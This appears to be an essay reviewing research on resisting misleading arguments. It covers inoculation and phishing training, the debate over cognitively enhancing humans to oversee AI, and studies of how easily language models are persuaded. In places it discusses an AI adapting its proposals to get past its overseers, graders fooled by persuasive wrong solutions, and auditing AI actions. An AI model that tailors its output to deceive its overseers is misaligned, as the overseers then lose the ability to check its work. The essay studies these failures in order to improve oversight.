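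The video clearly reduced sharing of manipulative posts in only one experiment, by 0.16 standard deviations. In that experiment, researchers had written every post in the feed to teach or test this one technique. The effect disappeared when the feed also contained other manipulation techniques, and the video did almost nothing when the posts were real tweets. But emotional tweets aren't necessarily misleading, so sharing them less would not always have been an improvement.

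McPhedran, Ratajczak and colleagues (2023) report a more encouraging result in *Psychological inoculation protects against the social media infodemic*. They showed 2,430 people in Britain real misinformation on a simulated social media platform, and inoculation reduced engagement with it more than labeling posts as false did. People can evidently apply what they learn to realistic material, but they don't do so reliably.

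It's also unclear how long the protection lasts. *Processing of misinformation as motivational and cognitive biases* cites research in which an inoculation against climate misinformation still gave full protection a week later. Maertens and colleagues followed players of Bad News for longer. Players who were tested regularly still gave false posts lower ratings after three months, but without those reminders the effect faded within two months. The reanalysis of that project found that players had become much more suspicious but no more discerning, so the lasting effect may have been suspicion.

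### Training and ability on one scale

Researchers usually report the effects of training and ability in different units. One measure that suits both is the area under the curve (AUC), the chance that a person rates a random true item above a random false one. Guessing gives 0.50 and perfect discernment gives 1. Under the usual assumptions of signal detection theory,

AUC = Φ(d′ / √2)

where Φ turns a position on the normal bell curve into the share of the curve below it. The estimates by Sultan and colleagues imply a d′ of about 0.86 for people one standard deviation below the average CRT score and 1.52 for people one standard deviation above it. The table converts these to AUC and compares them with two tests of Bad News.

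| Comparison | Lower CRT, or before the game | Higher CRT, or after the game | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| CRT score, two standard deviations apart | 0.73 | 0.86 | 0.13 |
| Bad News, 516 Swedish students | 0.87 | 0.91 | 0.04 |
| Bad News, 150 Indian adults | 0.73 | 0.72 | −0.01 |

Seabrooke and colleagues dismiss the Swedish gain as negligible because they list it as 0.06 standard deviations. That figure is too low if the averages are correct. Scores between 0 and 1 that average 0.87 can't have a standard deviation above 0.34, so a gain of 0.04 must be at least 0.12 standard deviations. The Swedish study had no control group, though, and the students rated the same items twice, so practice could explain the improvement. The unexplained gain in the first Indian study would be about 0.09 standard deviations if scores there varied as much as in the repeat.

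On these figures, the difference between reflective and unreflective people is larger than any improvement from the game, but the two aren't directly comparable. High and low scorers on the CRT are different people, who may also differ in knowledge and interest in the news, so making someone more reflective might not give them the whole 0.13. The Bad News figures are changes in the same people after one short session. Sultan's participants judged real headlines, while researchers created many of the false posts in the game studies to display a particular technique. Nobody knows how to raise a person's CRT score by two standard deviations, so a small gain from training may still be more useful in practice.

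#### Whether clever people gain more from training

Intelligent people might learn more from training against manipulation, or they might gain less because they already notice most tricks. The most direct test comes from *Psychological inoculation strategies to fight climate disinformation across 12 countries*, which had 6,816 participants and measured reflection with a second version of the CRT. Some inoculations appealed to reasoning, for instance by explaining the scientific consensus, and others to trust, morality or positive emotion. Overall, reflective people gained neither more nor less from inoculation (p = 0.61).

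Reflective people seemed to resist disinformation better after an inoculation that appealed to reasoning, and worse after one that appealed to trust or emotion, but the effect was tiny and the evidence weak (p = 0.036). The test measured people's feelings about action on climate change, so it can't show whether reflective people became better at telling true claims from false ones.

### Warnings without a lesson

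Warning people takes much less effort than fully inoculating them. *Forewarned and Forearmed?*, a pair of meta-analyses by Wood and Quinn from 2003, examined what happens when people learn that someone is about to try to persuade them. In 17 comparisons, warned people were 0.38 standard deviations less persuaded than people who heard the same message without a warning. In seven comparisons, warned people were still 0.21 standard deviations closer to the message's position than people who had heard nothing. If the two sets of studies are comparable, the warning removed about two-thirds of the message's effect.

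Warnings helped people resist persuasion almost only when they cared about the outcome. Warnings raised resistance by 0.92 standard deviations when the issue would affect people soon, such as a new exam at their own university, and by about zero when it wouldn't. Distracting people between the warning and the message also removed the effect, so resistance seems to require some thinking before the message arrives. Wood and Quinn conclude that people use this thinking to support the view they already hold.

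This resistance looks more like suspicion than skill at judging arguments. The strength of a message's arguments made no detectable difference to how much a warning reduced persuasion, so warned people may resist a good argument about as much as a bad one.

Warnings can backfire before the message arrives. In 20 comparisons, people who expected a message moved 0.37 standard deviations toward its position before hearing it. The shift was larger when they expected an expert (0.71), and it disappeared if the researchers canceled the message. Wood and Quinn think people give in early so they won't feel gullible later. Telling someone that an AI system is extraordinarily persuasive might have the same effect.

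### Phishing training and debiasing

Phishing training is a good test of whether lessons carry over to ordinary life, because employers can send fake phishing emails to staff who aren't expecting them. For *Understanding the Efficacy of Phishing Training in Practice* (2025), Ho, Mirian and colleagues sent ten such emails over eight months to more than 19,500 employees of a San Diego health system. Some employees who clicked on a link received training on the spot. Trained employees fell for the emails only 1.7 percentage points less often than untrained ones. Employees who had recently completed the yearly security course did not do significantly better than those who had completed it longer ago.

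The choice of email mattered far more, as it did in earlier phishing experiments. Fewer than 2% of recipients clicked on a link to update a password, while about 31% clicked on one about a change in vacation policy. Three-quarters of visits to the training page lasted a minute or less. People who completed an interactive version of the training did better later, but they may have been more careful to begin with. An earlier 15-month study by Lain and colleagues, of more than 14,000 employees at one company, found that training people after they clicked could make them more likely to fall for later phishing emails.

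Training against general biases has a better record. Carey Morewedge and colleagues tested games and videos that taught people about biases such as anchoring and the bias blind spot. The games reduced bias by at least 32% immediately and at least 24% two months or more later. The videos reduced it by about 19% at both times. The games gave players practice and personal feedback, which may be why they worked better at first.

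A later study tested this kind of training on 290 graduate students who didn't know that anyone was measuring their bias. They worked through a business case based on the decision to launch the space shuttle *Challenger*. Students who had already taken the training were 29% less likely to choose the inferior solution that fitted their initial hypothesis. Because they weren't looking for a trick, this is better evidence of transfer than a recognition test would be. But the case had no opponent who could change tactics, and the students' schedules, rather than random assignment, determined when they took the training.

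### Preparing people for persuasion by AI

Nobody seems to have published a large trial of inoculation against arguments from a language model. The closest evidence suggests that warnings and general instruction are not enough. Participants in the experiments by Jones and colleagues knew that their adviser might be wrong, yet most of those who were unsure of their answer deferred to the adviser. Wrong recommendations lowered the Pakistani doctors' scores even though the doctors had taken a course on evaluating AI output, but their scores might have been even lower without the course.

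Existing lessons may also teach people to look for the wrong things. Bad News covers trolling, conspiracy theories and emotional language, while language models seem to persuade mainly by making many factual claims. Someone trained to notice angry words would find nothing unusual in a calm answer containing dozens of statistics, several of them false. A model could also learn during training to avoid any technique its judges recognize.

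### Defenses that don't depend on judging the argument

People can also protect themselves by checking who is making an argument and relying less on their own opinion of it. Sam Wineburg and Sarah McGrew watched ten historians, ten professional fact-checkers and 25 Stanford undergraduates evaluate unfamiliar websites. The historians and students often stayed on a site and judged it by its appearance and content. The fact-checkers soon left to find out what others said about the organization behind it, a habit called lateral reading, and they reached better conclusions in less time. There is no reason to think the fact-checkers were more intelligent than the historians, but they had a better procedure, which didn't require them to refute the site's claims themselves.

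Waiting is another defense. It removes the pressure of scammers' deadlines and gives people time to check. Much of the effect of a conversation with AI also fades over the following months. However, the effect can fade whether or not what people heard was true, so a person who waits for it to fade will also lose the benefit of a good argument.

Asking someone else can improve discernment as well as caution. Suppose Judge A, who accepts 80% of sound arguments and 40% of misleading ones, acts on an argument only if a second, equally able judge independently accepts it too. Together they accept 64% of sound arguments (0.8 × 0.8) and 16% of misleading ones (0.4 × 0.4), which raises d′ from 1.09 to about 1.35. This gain of 0.26 is nearly as large as the 0.33 associated with a one-standard-deviation increase in CRT score. The gain disappears if both judges always make the same mistakes, so the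 best person to ask is someone who knows different things and hasn't heard the speaker's pitch.

#### Declining to be persuaded

The psychiatrist and blogger Scott Alexander defends a more radical policy in his essay *Epistemic Learned Helplessness*. In fields like ancient history, he refuses to change his mind however good an argument sounds, because his feeling of being convinced is no evidence that the argument is right. He reached this conclusion after reading Immanuel Velikovsky, who proposed a drastic revision of ancient history. Velikovsky seemed obviously right until Alexander read the rebuttals, which seemed obviously right until he read the replies to them. He stopped going back and forth only after reading other cranks, who were just as convincing but contradicted one another.

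This can be sound reasoning. By Bayes' rule, hearing a convincing argument should change a person's odds as follows:

odds afterward = odds before × (chance that a sound argument convinces them / chance that a misleading one does)

Judge A is convinced by 80% of sound arguments and 40% of misleading ones. The ratio is 2, so being convinced doubles the odds that the argument is sound. If a skilled sophist can convince A with 80% of misleading arguments too, the ratio is 1 and being convinced should not change the odds. Alexander thinks many people are therefore right to refuse strange conclusions, since clever speakers could otherwise talk them into anything. Intelligent people who take arguments seriously may be in more danger, because they are willing to act on conclusions that others would dismiss as absurd.

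People who refuse to listen to arguments also reject the good ones. Suppose half of all arguments are sound, accepting a sound one gains 1 unit, and accepting a misleading one loses L units. Out of 100 arguments of each kind, Judge A accepts 80 sound ones and 40 misleading ones, so A does better by listening if L is less than 2. Judge B accepts as many sound ones but only 20 misleading ones, so B does better by listening if L is less than 4. People who judge well therefore lose the most by refusing, and refusing makes most sense when mistakes are very harmful or the opponent is too skilled for the judge. But nobody can be sure of these numbers for themselves, and people who overestimate their judgment will listen too often.

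Alexander doesn't recommend rejecting every argument. He still trusts his own reasoning on most subjects, and he accepts that some people have to take unusual ideas seriously for anyone to find out which are right.

Another danger is that people may reject arguments selectively. Someone who says "I don't trust clever arguments" whenever they dislike a conclusion can use that excuse to dismiss any evidence. A rule fixed in advance is harder to abuse. For example, a person might decide never to move savings on the day someone asks them to, however good the reasons seem.

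## What the evidence implies for cognitively enhanced overseers

A rule like that one works around the weaknesses of human judgment. Some people who fear advanced AI would rather improve that judgment by making humans more intelligent. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a researcher who has long warned that AI could kill everyone, doubts that people of today's ability can solve alignment, the problem of building AI that does what people want. In a remark quoted in *Upgrading the AI Safety Community*, a forum post, he guesses that they could work on it for a hundred years and still choose "a plausible-sounding non-solution," which would amount to being fooled by their own arguments.

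### The case for enhancement

*Why would making humans smarter help?*, an online supplement to Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, compares today's researchers to alchemists. In principle, a person should be able to tell whether they can turn lead into gold or only think they can, but the alchemists couldn't. Yudkowsky and Soares think that people one or two steps beyond Einstein might notice when they were rationalizing or favoring their own theories. Such people would still make plenty of mistakes but would no longer be systematically overconfident.

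This proposal is for enhanced people to solve the alignment problem themselves. Yudkowsky and Soares distrust leaving alignment research to AI because nobody could check whether its proposals were safe. An enhanced overseer would instead have to do that checking. This is harder in one respect than checking one's own ideas, because an AI trained to win approval may adapt its proposals to get past the overseer.

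Tsvi Benson-Tilsen, who works on human intelligence amplification, has a more precise target. In *Overview of strong human intelligence amplification methods*, he proposes creating many people seven standard deviations above the mean, which corresponds to an IQ of 205 and would occur naturally about once in a trillion people. His preferred method is to choose or edit genomes using a polygenic score, which adds up the small effects of many genetic variants. The expected gain is

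gain in intelligence = √(share of variation the score explains) × gain in the score

Existing scores explain a little over a ninth of the variation in IQ, so their correlation with IQ is about a third, the square root of a ninth. A genome 10 standard deviations above average on the score should therefore add about 3.3 standard deviations of intelligence, or 50 IQ points, which is less than half of the target.

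Benson-Tilsen wants wisdom and judgment as well as cleverness. He says these depend partly on "mental software," such as the practice of noticing one's own rationalizations, but that better brains would improve them too. In *HIA and X-risk part 1* (2025), on human intelligence amplification (HIA) and existential risk, he responds to people who say the world needs better values instead of higher IQs. He argues that good judgment is a difficult cognitive task and that even values depend on understanding.

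He accepts that very smart people can talk themselves into false beliefs, but thinks that understanding makes this harder. People easily persuade themselves not to worry about something abstract and twenty years away, but they rarely jump off a roof believing they can fly. Knowledge can make an abstract danger feel concrete, as when someone who understands how HIV spreads recoils from a used needle. His view agrees with Jones and colleagues' finding that people who were confident in a correct answer were harder to talk out of it. But this protection applies to subjects a person understands, and overseers would need it most on subjects the AI understands better than they do.

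Benson-Tilsen also uses the reversal test, which asks people who oppose raising a trait whether they would favor lowering it. Few people think that making humanity less intelligent would reduce the danger from AI, and it would be a strange coincidence if the present level were exactly right. He says this isn't a proof.

### The case against

In *HIA and X-risk part 2*, Benson-Tilsen also lists many reasons why his project might do harm, though he doesn't believe all of them. One is that enhancement may raise IQ without raising wisdom, because wisdom isn't easy to measure the way IQ is. He compares this to giving a three-year-old an adult's strength without an adult's self-control. He also suspects that alignment research depends heavily on traits such as patience and the humility to look for flaws in one's own reasoning, which are less tied to IQ than technical problem-solving is.

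He also worries that people who are used to being the smartest in the room may stop listening to correction, and that everyone else would find it harder to detect when such people were mistaken, lying or overconfident. He adds that the first enhanced people might make the same mistakes and check one another less if they formed a close community. If Mercier and Sperber are right that people are lazy about their own arguments and rely on others to object, an overseer whose reasoning nobody else can follow would lose the protection of those objections.

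In Gizmodo's *Is human super intelligence a bad idea*, the philosopher Mark Walker similarly worries that enhanced people could be brilliant at physics but pig-headed. He thinks enhancement might work if it also increased self-reflection and modesty.

Beren Millidge, an AI researcher, makes a broader objection in *The Biosingularity Alignment Problem Seems Harder than AI Alignment* (2025). If society came to depend on enhanced people, it would have to ensure they shared its values, and he thinks this is harder with people than with machines. Developers can read an AI system's written reasoning, copy the system, pause it and restore an earlier version. Nobody can do these things with a person, and every enhanced person would be different. Humans are also known to scheme and to behave worse as they gain power. He adds that too few extremely able people exist for anyone to predict reliably what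 enhanced people would be like.

Some of this disagreement comes from imagining different projects. Millidge has in mind IQs of 300 or more and perhaps ten million enhanced births a year. Yudkowsky and Soares want to raise intelligence modestly and gradually in people chosen for their visible altruism, who would have the same basic emotions as everyone else. They still think a power grab is a reasonable worry, and say the work would need well-designed institutions.

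Neither side expects enhanced people soon. Millidge estimates it would take 40 to 50 years, including at least 20 for the first generation to grow up. Yudkowsky and Soares say the plan can't run alongside a race to build more powerful AI, because the enhanced researchers would need years or decades to do their work. So even by its supporters' account, enhancement can't supply overseers for the systems companies are building now.

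### Stretching the evidence beyond the people tested

Most research on misleading arguments has studied students and members of the public, often using tests that can't measure ability much above theirs. For example, many people already answer all three CRT questions correctly, so someone with an IQ of 205 could not score any higher than they do.

Suppose, though, that the known relationships continued in a straight line. The gain in another trait would then follow the same arithmetic as Benson-Tilsen's genetic calculation:

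expected gain in judging arguments = correlation × gain in intelligence

Stanovich and West found a correlation of about 0.37 between students' SAT scores and how well they judged everyday arguments. At that rate, a person seven standard deviations above average in intelligence, which is higher than anyone alive, would be about 2.6 standard deviations above average at judging arguments (0.37 × 7). About one in 200 people already judge arguments that well, and an employer could find one by testing a few hundred applicants.

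That estimate is probably too low, since studies of students tend to understate correlations with ability. If the true correlation were 0.6, the gain would be 4.2 standard deviations, a level that only about one person in 75,000 reaches. Both numbers depend too heavily on the correlation to be reliable. Still, the calculation suggests that testing directly for judgment could achieve much of what enhancement promises, unless intelligence and judgment are strongly correlated.

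The same correlation could also overstate the gain. Students with high SAT scores may have read more, attended better schools or had friends who enjoy arguing, and any of these could have taught them to assess arguments. Raising someone's intelligence would not give them those experiences. But a child enhanced before birth might seek them out, so the full benefit might appear only after years of learning.

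Enhancement might also leave people's motives and habits unchanged. More intelligent students generally showed as much myside bias as others. An enhanced overseer who had staked a career on a safety method might be as reluctant as anyone else to look for its flaws, and better at answering people who found them. Yudkowsky and Soares could reply that awareness of one's own bias appears only at a level of intelligence nobody has tested. No existing study supports that claim or can rule it out.

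#### A worked example with need for cognition

Jones and colleagues found that people were 3.9 percentage points less likely to adopt a language model's answer for each standard deviation increase in need for cognition. If a model persuades 44% of people with average need for cognition, it would persuade about 32% of people three standard deviations higher, or 33% if the calculation uses a curve that can't fall below zero. These estimates depend on at least seven assumptions.

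- Need for cognition stands in for intelligence. The two are only weakly related. At the correlation of 0.19 that Frederick found, three standard deviations of intelligence would come with 0.57 of need for cognition, which would cut persuasion by about 2 points instead of 12.
- The effect is real. It narrowly missed significance after correction. People's overall scores on the questionnaire it came from pointed in the expected direction in all three experiments, but the link with being persuaded was statistically clear only in the largest one and in the pooled data.
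- Enjoying thought causes the resistance. People who enjoy thinking may simply know more.
- The line stays straight. If it did, the model would persuade nobody at a little over 11 standard deviations, and a negative share of people beyond that.
- People resist false advice more than true advice. If persuasion fell from 44% to 32% for both, they would be more stubborn but hardly more discerning.
- The questions stay the same. An organization would probably give its most able overseers its hardest cases.
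- The persuader stays the same. In Jones's last experiment, people agreed with GPT-5 18 points more often than with a human adviser, so a change of persuader can outweigh the whole 12-point gain.

### The most able people alive

Since the 1970s, the Study of Mathematically Precocious Youth has tracked Americans who did unusually well on the SAT, mostly before age 13. Even within the top 1%, those with higher scores went on to earn more doctorates and patents. Greater ability therefore still helps people who are already far above average, which supports the case for cognitive enhancement. But doctorates and patents measure how often people succeed, and someone who has many good ideas can still fail to recognize a bad one.

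Top forecasters are closer to what an overseer needs to be, because their predictions can be checked against outcomes. *Superforecasting* (Tetlock and Gardner, 2015) reports that the best forecasters in the Good Judgment Project scored higher than about 80% of the population on tests of intelligence and knowledge, while the project's ordinary forecasters scored higher than about 70%. Commitment to updating one's beliefs and improving oneself predicted who reached the top group about three times as well as intelligence did. But forecasting world events isn't a contest against someone trying to deceive the forecaster, so this is evidence about judgment under uncertainty rather than about resisting a sophist.

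Only a comparison of eminent scientists with other scientists could show whether brilliance makes people more prone to eccentric theories, so individual stories that seem to contradict the SAT study don't settle the question. Linus Pauling, who won two Nobel Prizes, promoted large doses of vitamin C as a treatment for cancer, which controlled trials did not support. Kary Mullis, who won the chemistry prize for a method of copying DNA, denied that HIV causes AIDS. People remember these beliefs because the men were famous. More than 600 people have won Nobel Prizes in the sciences. If 5% of them held some eccentric theory, there would be at least 30 such stories, even if such theories were twice as common among other scientists.

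Stories that favor enhancement have the same weakness. Yudkowsky and Soares cite Einstein, who worked out general relativity mostly by thinking, with little evidence. But he also spent about thirty years on a unified theory that never worked. Newton studied alchemy for years. His belief in it may have been reasonable given what people knew about matter at the time. If so, later experiments would have helped him more than greater intelligence.

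A commenter on *HIA and X-risk part 2* argues that intelligence must contribute little to strategic competence, because millions of people have IQs above 145 and almost none of them work on the danger from AI. The commenter cites the mathematician Terence Tao as one who doesn't. This argument assumes that working on the danger is the right choice for them. Someone might understand the danger and still prefer to work on number theory, or might disagree about how large the danger is.

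### Language models as judges

Researchers cannot raise a person's intelligence by several standard deviations, but they can give the same misleading arguments to weaker and stronger language models.

Stronger models are often harder to persuade. *Reasoning or Rambling?* (2025) had seven models, some in more than one mode, try to persuade one another, and found that weaker models gave way more easily. Letting a model reason before answering also generally made it more resistant. This is the closest analogue to raising the ability of a single mind, because the underlying model stays the same. *Assessing and Explaining the Persuadability of Large Language Models* (2026), a study of models as legal decision-makers, cites other work in which larger models and reasoning models were harder to persuade.

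The pattern has exceptions. *Confident but Conflicted* (2026) found that the most persuadable of four models was Llama-3.3-70B, which it describes as the largest, and that the smallest was among the most resistant. However, the challenges were to overstated or absolute claims, so giving way may sometimes have been the better response.

#### Accepting correction

A judge also has to change its mind when it is wrong, and stronger models don't always do this better. *Persuasion Dynamics in LLMs* (2025) found that the small model Llama-3.1-8B accepted 98.7% of valid corrections on a set of difficult exam questions, compared with 85.3% for the much more capable GPT-4o. The researchers suspect that GPT-4o relied too much on its own knowledge, while Llama deferred to almost anything it was told.

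Firmness against false claims and openness to correction can also vary separately. *Geometric Parrots* (2026) asked models spatial and physical questions about images, then challenged their answers 32,270 times. False assertions made models abandon their answers in 6% to 73% of cases, depending on the model, after subtracting how often each model changed its answer anyway. The models' accuracy before the challenges varied much less, from 41% to 69%. Gemini 3.8 Flash gave in the least but also accepted the fewest corrections. Grok 4.6 gave in about as rarely and accepted substantially more corrections.

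Attempts to make a model less easily led also tend to make it less open to correction. *Conformity Mitigations in Large Language Models Lie on a Single Resistance-Receptivity Frontier* (2026) measured how often a model kept a right answer when its peers all gave the same wrong one, and how often it gave up a wrong answer when they all gave the right one. Methods that improved one score lowered the other. In signal detection terms, they moved the model's threshold for changing its answer without making it better at telling when its peers were right. The paper predicts that a method will escape this trade-off only if it gives the model evidence that tracks the truth, which the model must be able to produce.

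#### A physician with a perfect record

Zhu, Pan and colleagues (2026) report enough detail in *AI Can Be Easily Persuaded in Clinical Decision Making* to separate discernment from willingness to defer. They gave three models 308 medical exam questions along with a physician's answer. In one condition, the models were also told that the physician had been right about all nine previous cases, but were not shown those cases. The table shows how often each model switched from a wrong answer to the physician's right one, and from a right answer to the physician's wrong one. The d′ values are calculated from these rates.

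| Model (accuracy alone) | Physician's record | Wrong answer corrected | Right answer abandoned | d′ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o (71.4%) | None given | 22.7% | 3.1% | 1.1 |
| GPT-4o | 9 out of 9 | 59.1% | 12.0% | 1.4 |
| Qwen3.7-plus (75.0%) | None given | 29.9% | 3.1% | 1.3 |
| Qwen3.7-plus | 9 out of 9 | 32.5% | 4.8% | 1.2 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 (80.8%) | None given | 32.2% | 1.6% | 1.7 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 9 out of 9 | 69.5% | 11.1% | 1.7 |

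Claude Sonnet 5, the most accurate model, was also the best at telling good advice from bad. But one unverified sentence about the physician's record made it about seven times as likely to abandon a right answer. Its d′, which measures how well it told good advice from bad, barely changed because it also accepted far more good advice. Deferring to someone with a perfect record is sensible if the record is real, but a sophist can falsely claim to have one. The d′ values are rough because the model initially got only about 59 questions wrong.

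Reasons influenced the models more than professional titles did. GPT-4o corrected 58.0% of its wrong answers when a medical student gave valid reasons, but only 36.4% when a specialist gave none. The models also gave up about 30% of their correct answers when a physician supported a wrong answer with a plausible but fabricated explanation.

No level of capability has yet made models immune to persuasion. *Can You Trick the Grader?* (2025) tested 14 models as graders of mathematics solutions, where persuasive language should make no difference. All of them often gave inflated scores to wrong solutions that used techniques such as appeals to authority or emotion. Rahman and colleagues tested GPT-4o and the much smaller Qwen-2.5-7B as judges, and both became less accurate when a lone consultant argued for the wrong answer. The smaller model responded equally to strong and weak consultants, which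 suggests that it was barely sensitive to the quality of their arguments.

#### How far the comparison holds

A language model is a poor stand-in for a person in several ways. Developers train models to be helpful, so a model that changes its answer may be accommodating the user rather than responding to the argument. Strong and weak models usually differ in training as well as ability, which may explain why models of similar accuracy can differ so much in how readily they change their answers.

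Models and people also responded differently to debate in experiments by Carro and colleagues. Human judges improved on average, but models whose instructions gave them false beliefs rarely recovered. In one comparison of models with false beliefs, debate lowered GPT-5.2's accuracy from 17% to 6% and raised Gemini 2.5 Pro's from 4% to 20%. These models may have been following their instructions to hold the belief rather than being fooled. Still, greater capability did not enable a judge to overcome a false starting belief, and enhanced humans might have the same difficulty for different reasons.

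### What to select and train for instead

The UK's AI Security Institute lists several other ways to improve human supervision in its research agenda, *Cognitive Science*. One is calibration, the match between how confident people are and how often they are right. Well-calibrated judges are useful even if they are often unsure, because an organization can give their verdicts the right weight. If judges err independently, the best weight for one who is right a share p of the time is

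weight = ln(p / (1 − p))

A judge who is right 90% of the time gets a weight of 2.2, and one who is right 60% of the time gets 0.4, so the better judge should outvote five of the others. But if that judge claims to be 90% reliable and is really 60% reliable, this rule lets one overconfident person override five equally reliable judges. Selecting for calibration would guard against the failure that Walker and Benson-Tilsen fear in enhanced people.

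AISI also asks whether overseers can learn to use their time well. In theory, they should decide quickly on the easiest cases and on the hardest ones, where more thought won't help, and save their effort for those in between. Other useful skills include asking an AI system questions that would expose an error, and relying on an AI assistant neither too much nor too little. These skills are distinct from intelligence, and people can practice them all.

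Attention is a separate problem, because almost all the actions that an AI system's auditor sees may be harmless. Suppose one action in 1,000 is harmful, and the auditor is as good as Judge B, who rejects 80% of bad cases and 20% of good ones. The auditor will raise about 200 false alarms for every 1,000 actions, and only about one alarm in 250 will be genuine. Even a very intelligent auditor could get bored or stop trusting the alarms, and so miss harmful actions. Airport security staff face the same problem, so some scanners occasionally insert an image of a fake weapon. Auditors of AI systems could review planted failures in the same way.

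The procedure can also make up for a weaker judge. In the debate training by Kenton and colleagues, an extra turn for rebuttal did this. With that turn, the weaker judge's verdicts also lost reliability no faster than the stronger judge's did without it, though they were less reliable from the start.

An organization could test candidates for most of these qualities before hiring them. It could give them questions with known answers, have a trained persuader argue for the right answer half the time and a wrong one the other half, and record their verdicts and confidence. High d′ and good calibration would count for more than an IQ score. The organization would have to repeat the test with each new generation of models, because people who resist the current models' arguments may still be misled by more persuasive ones.
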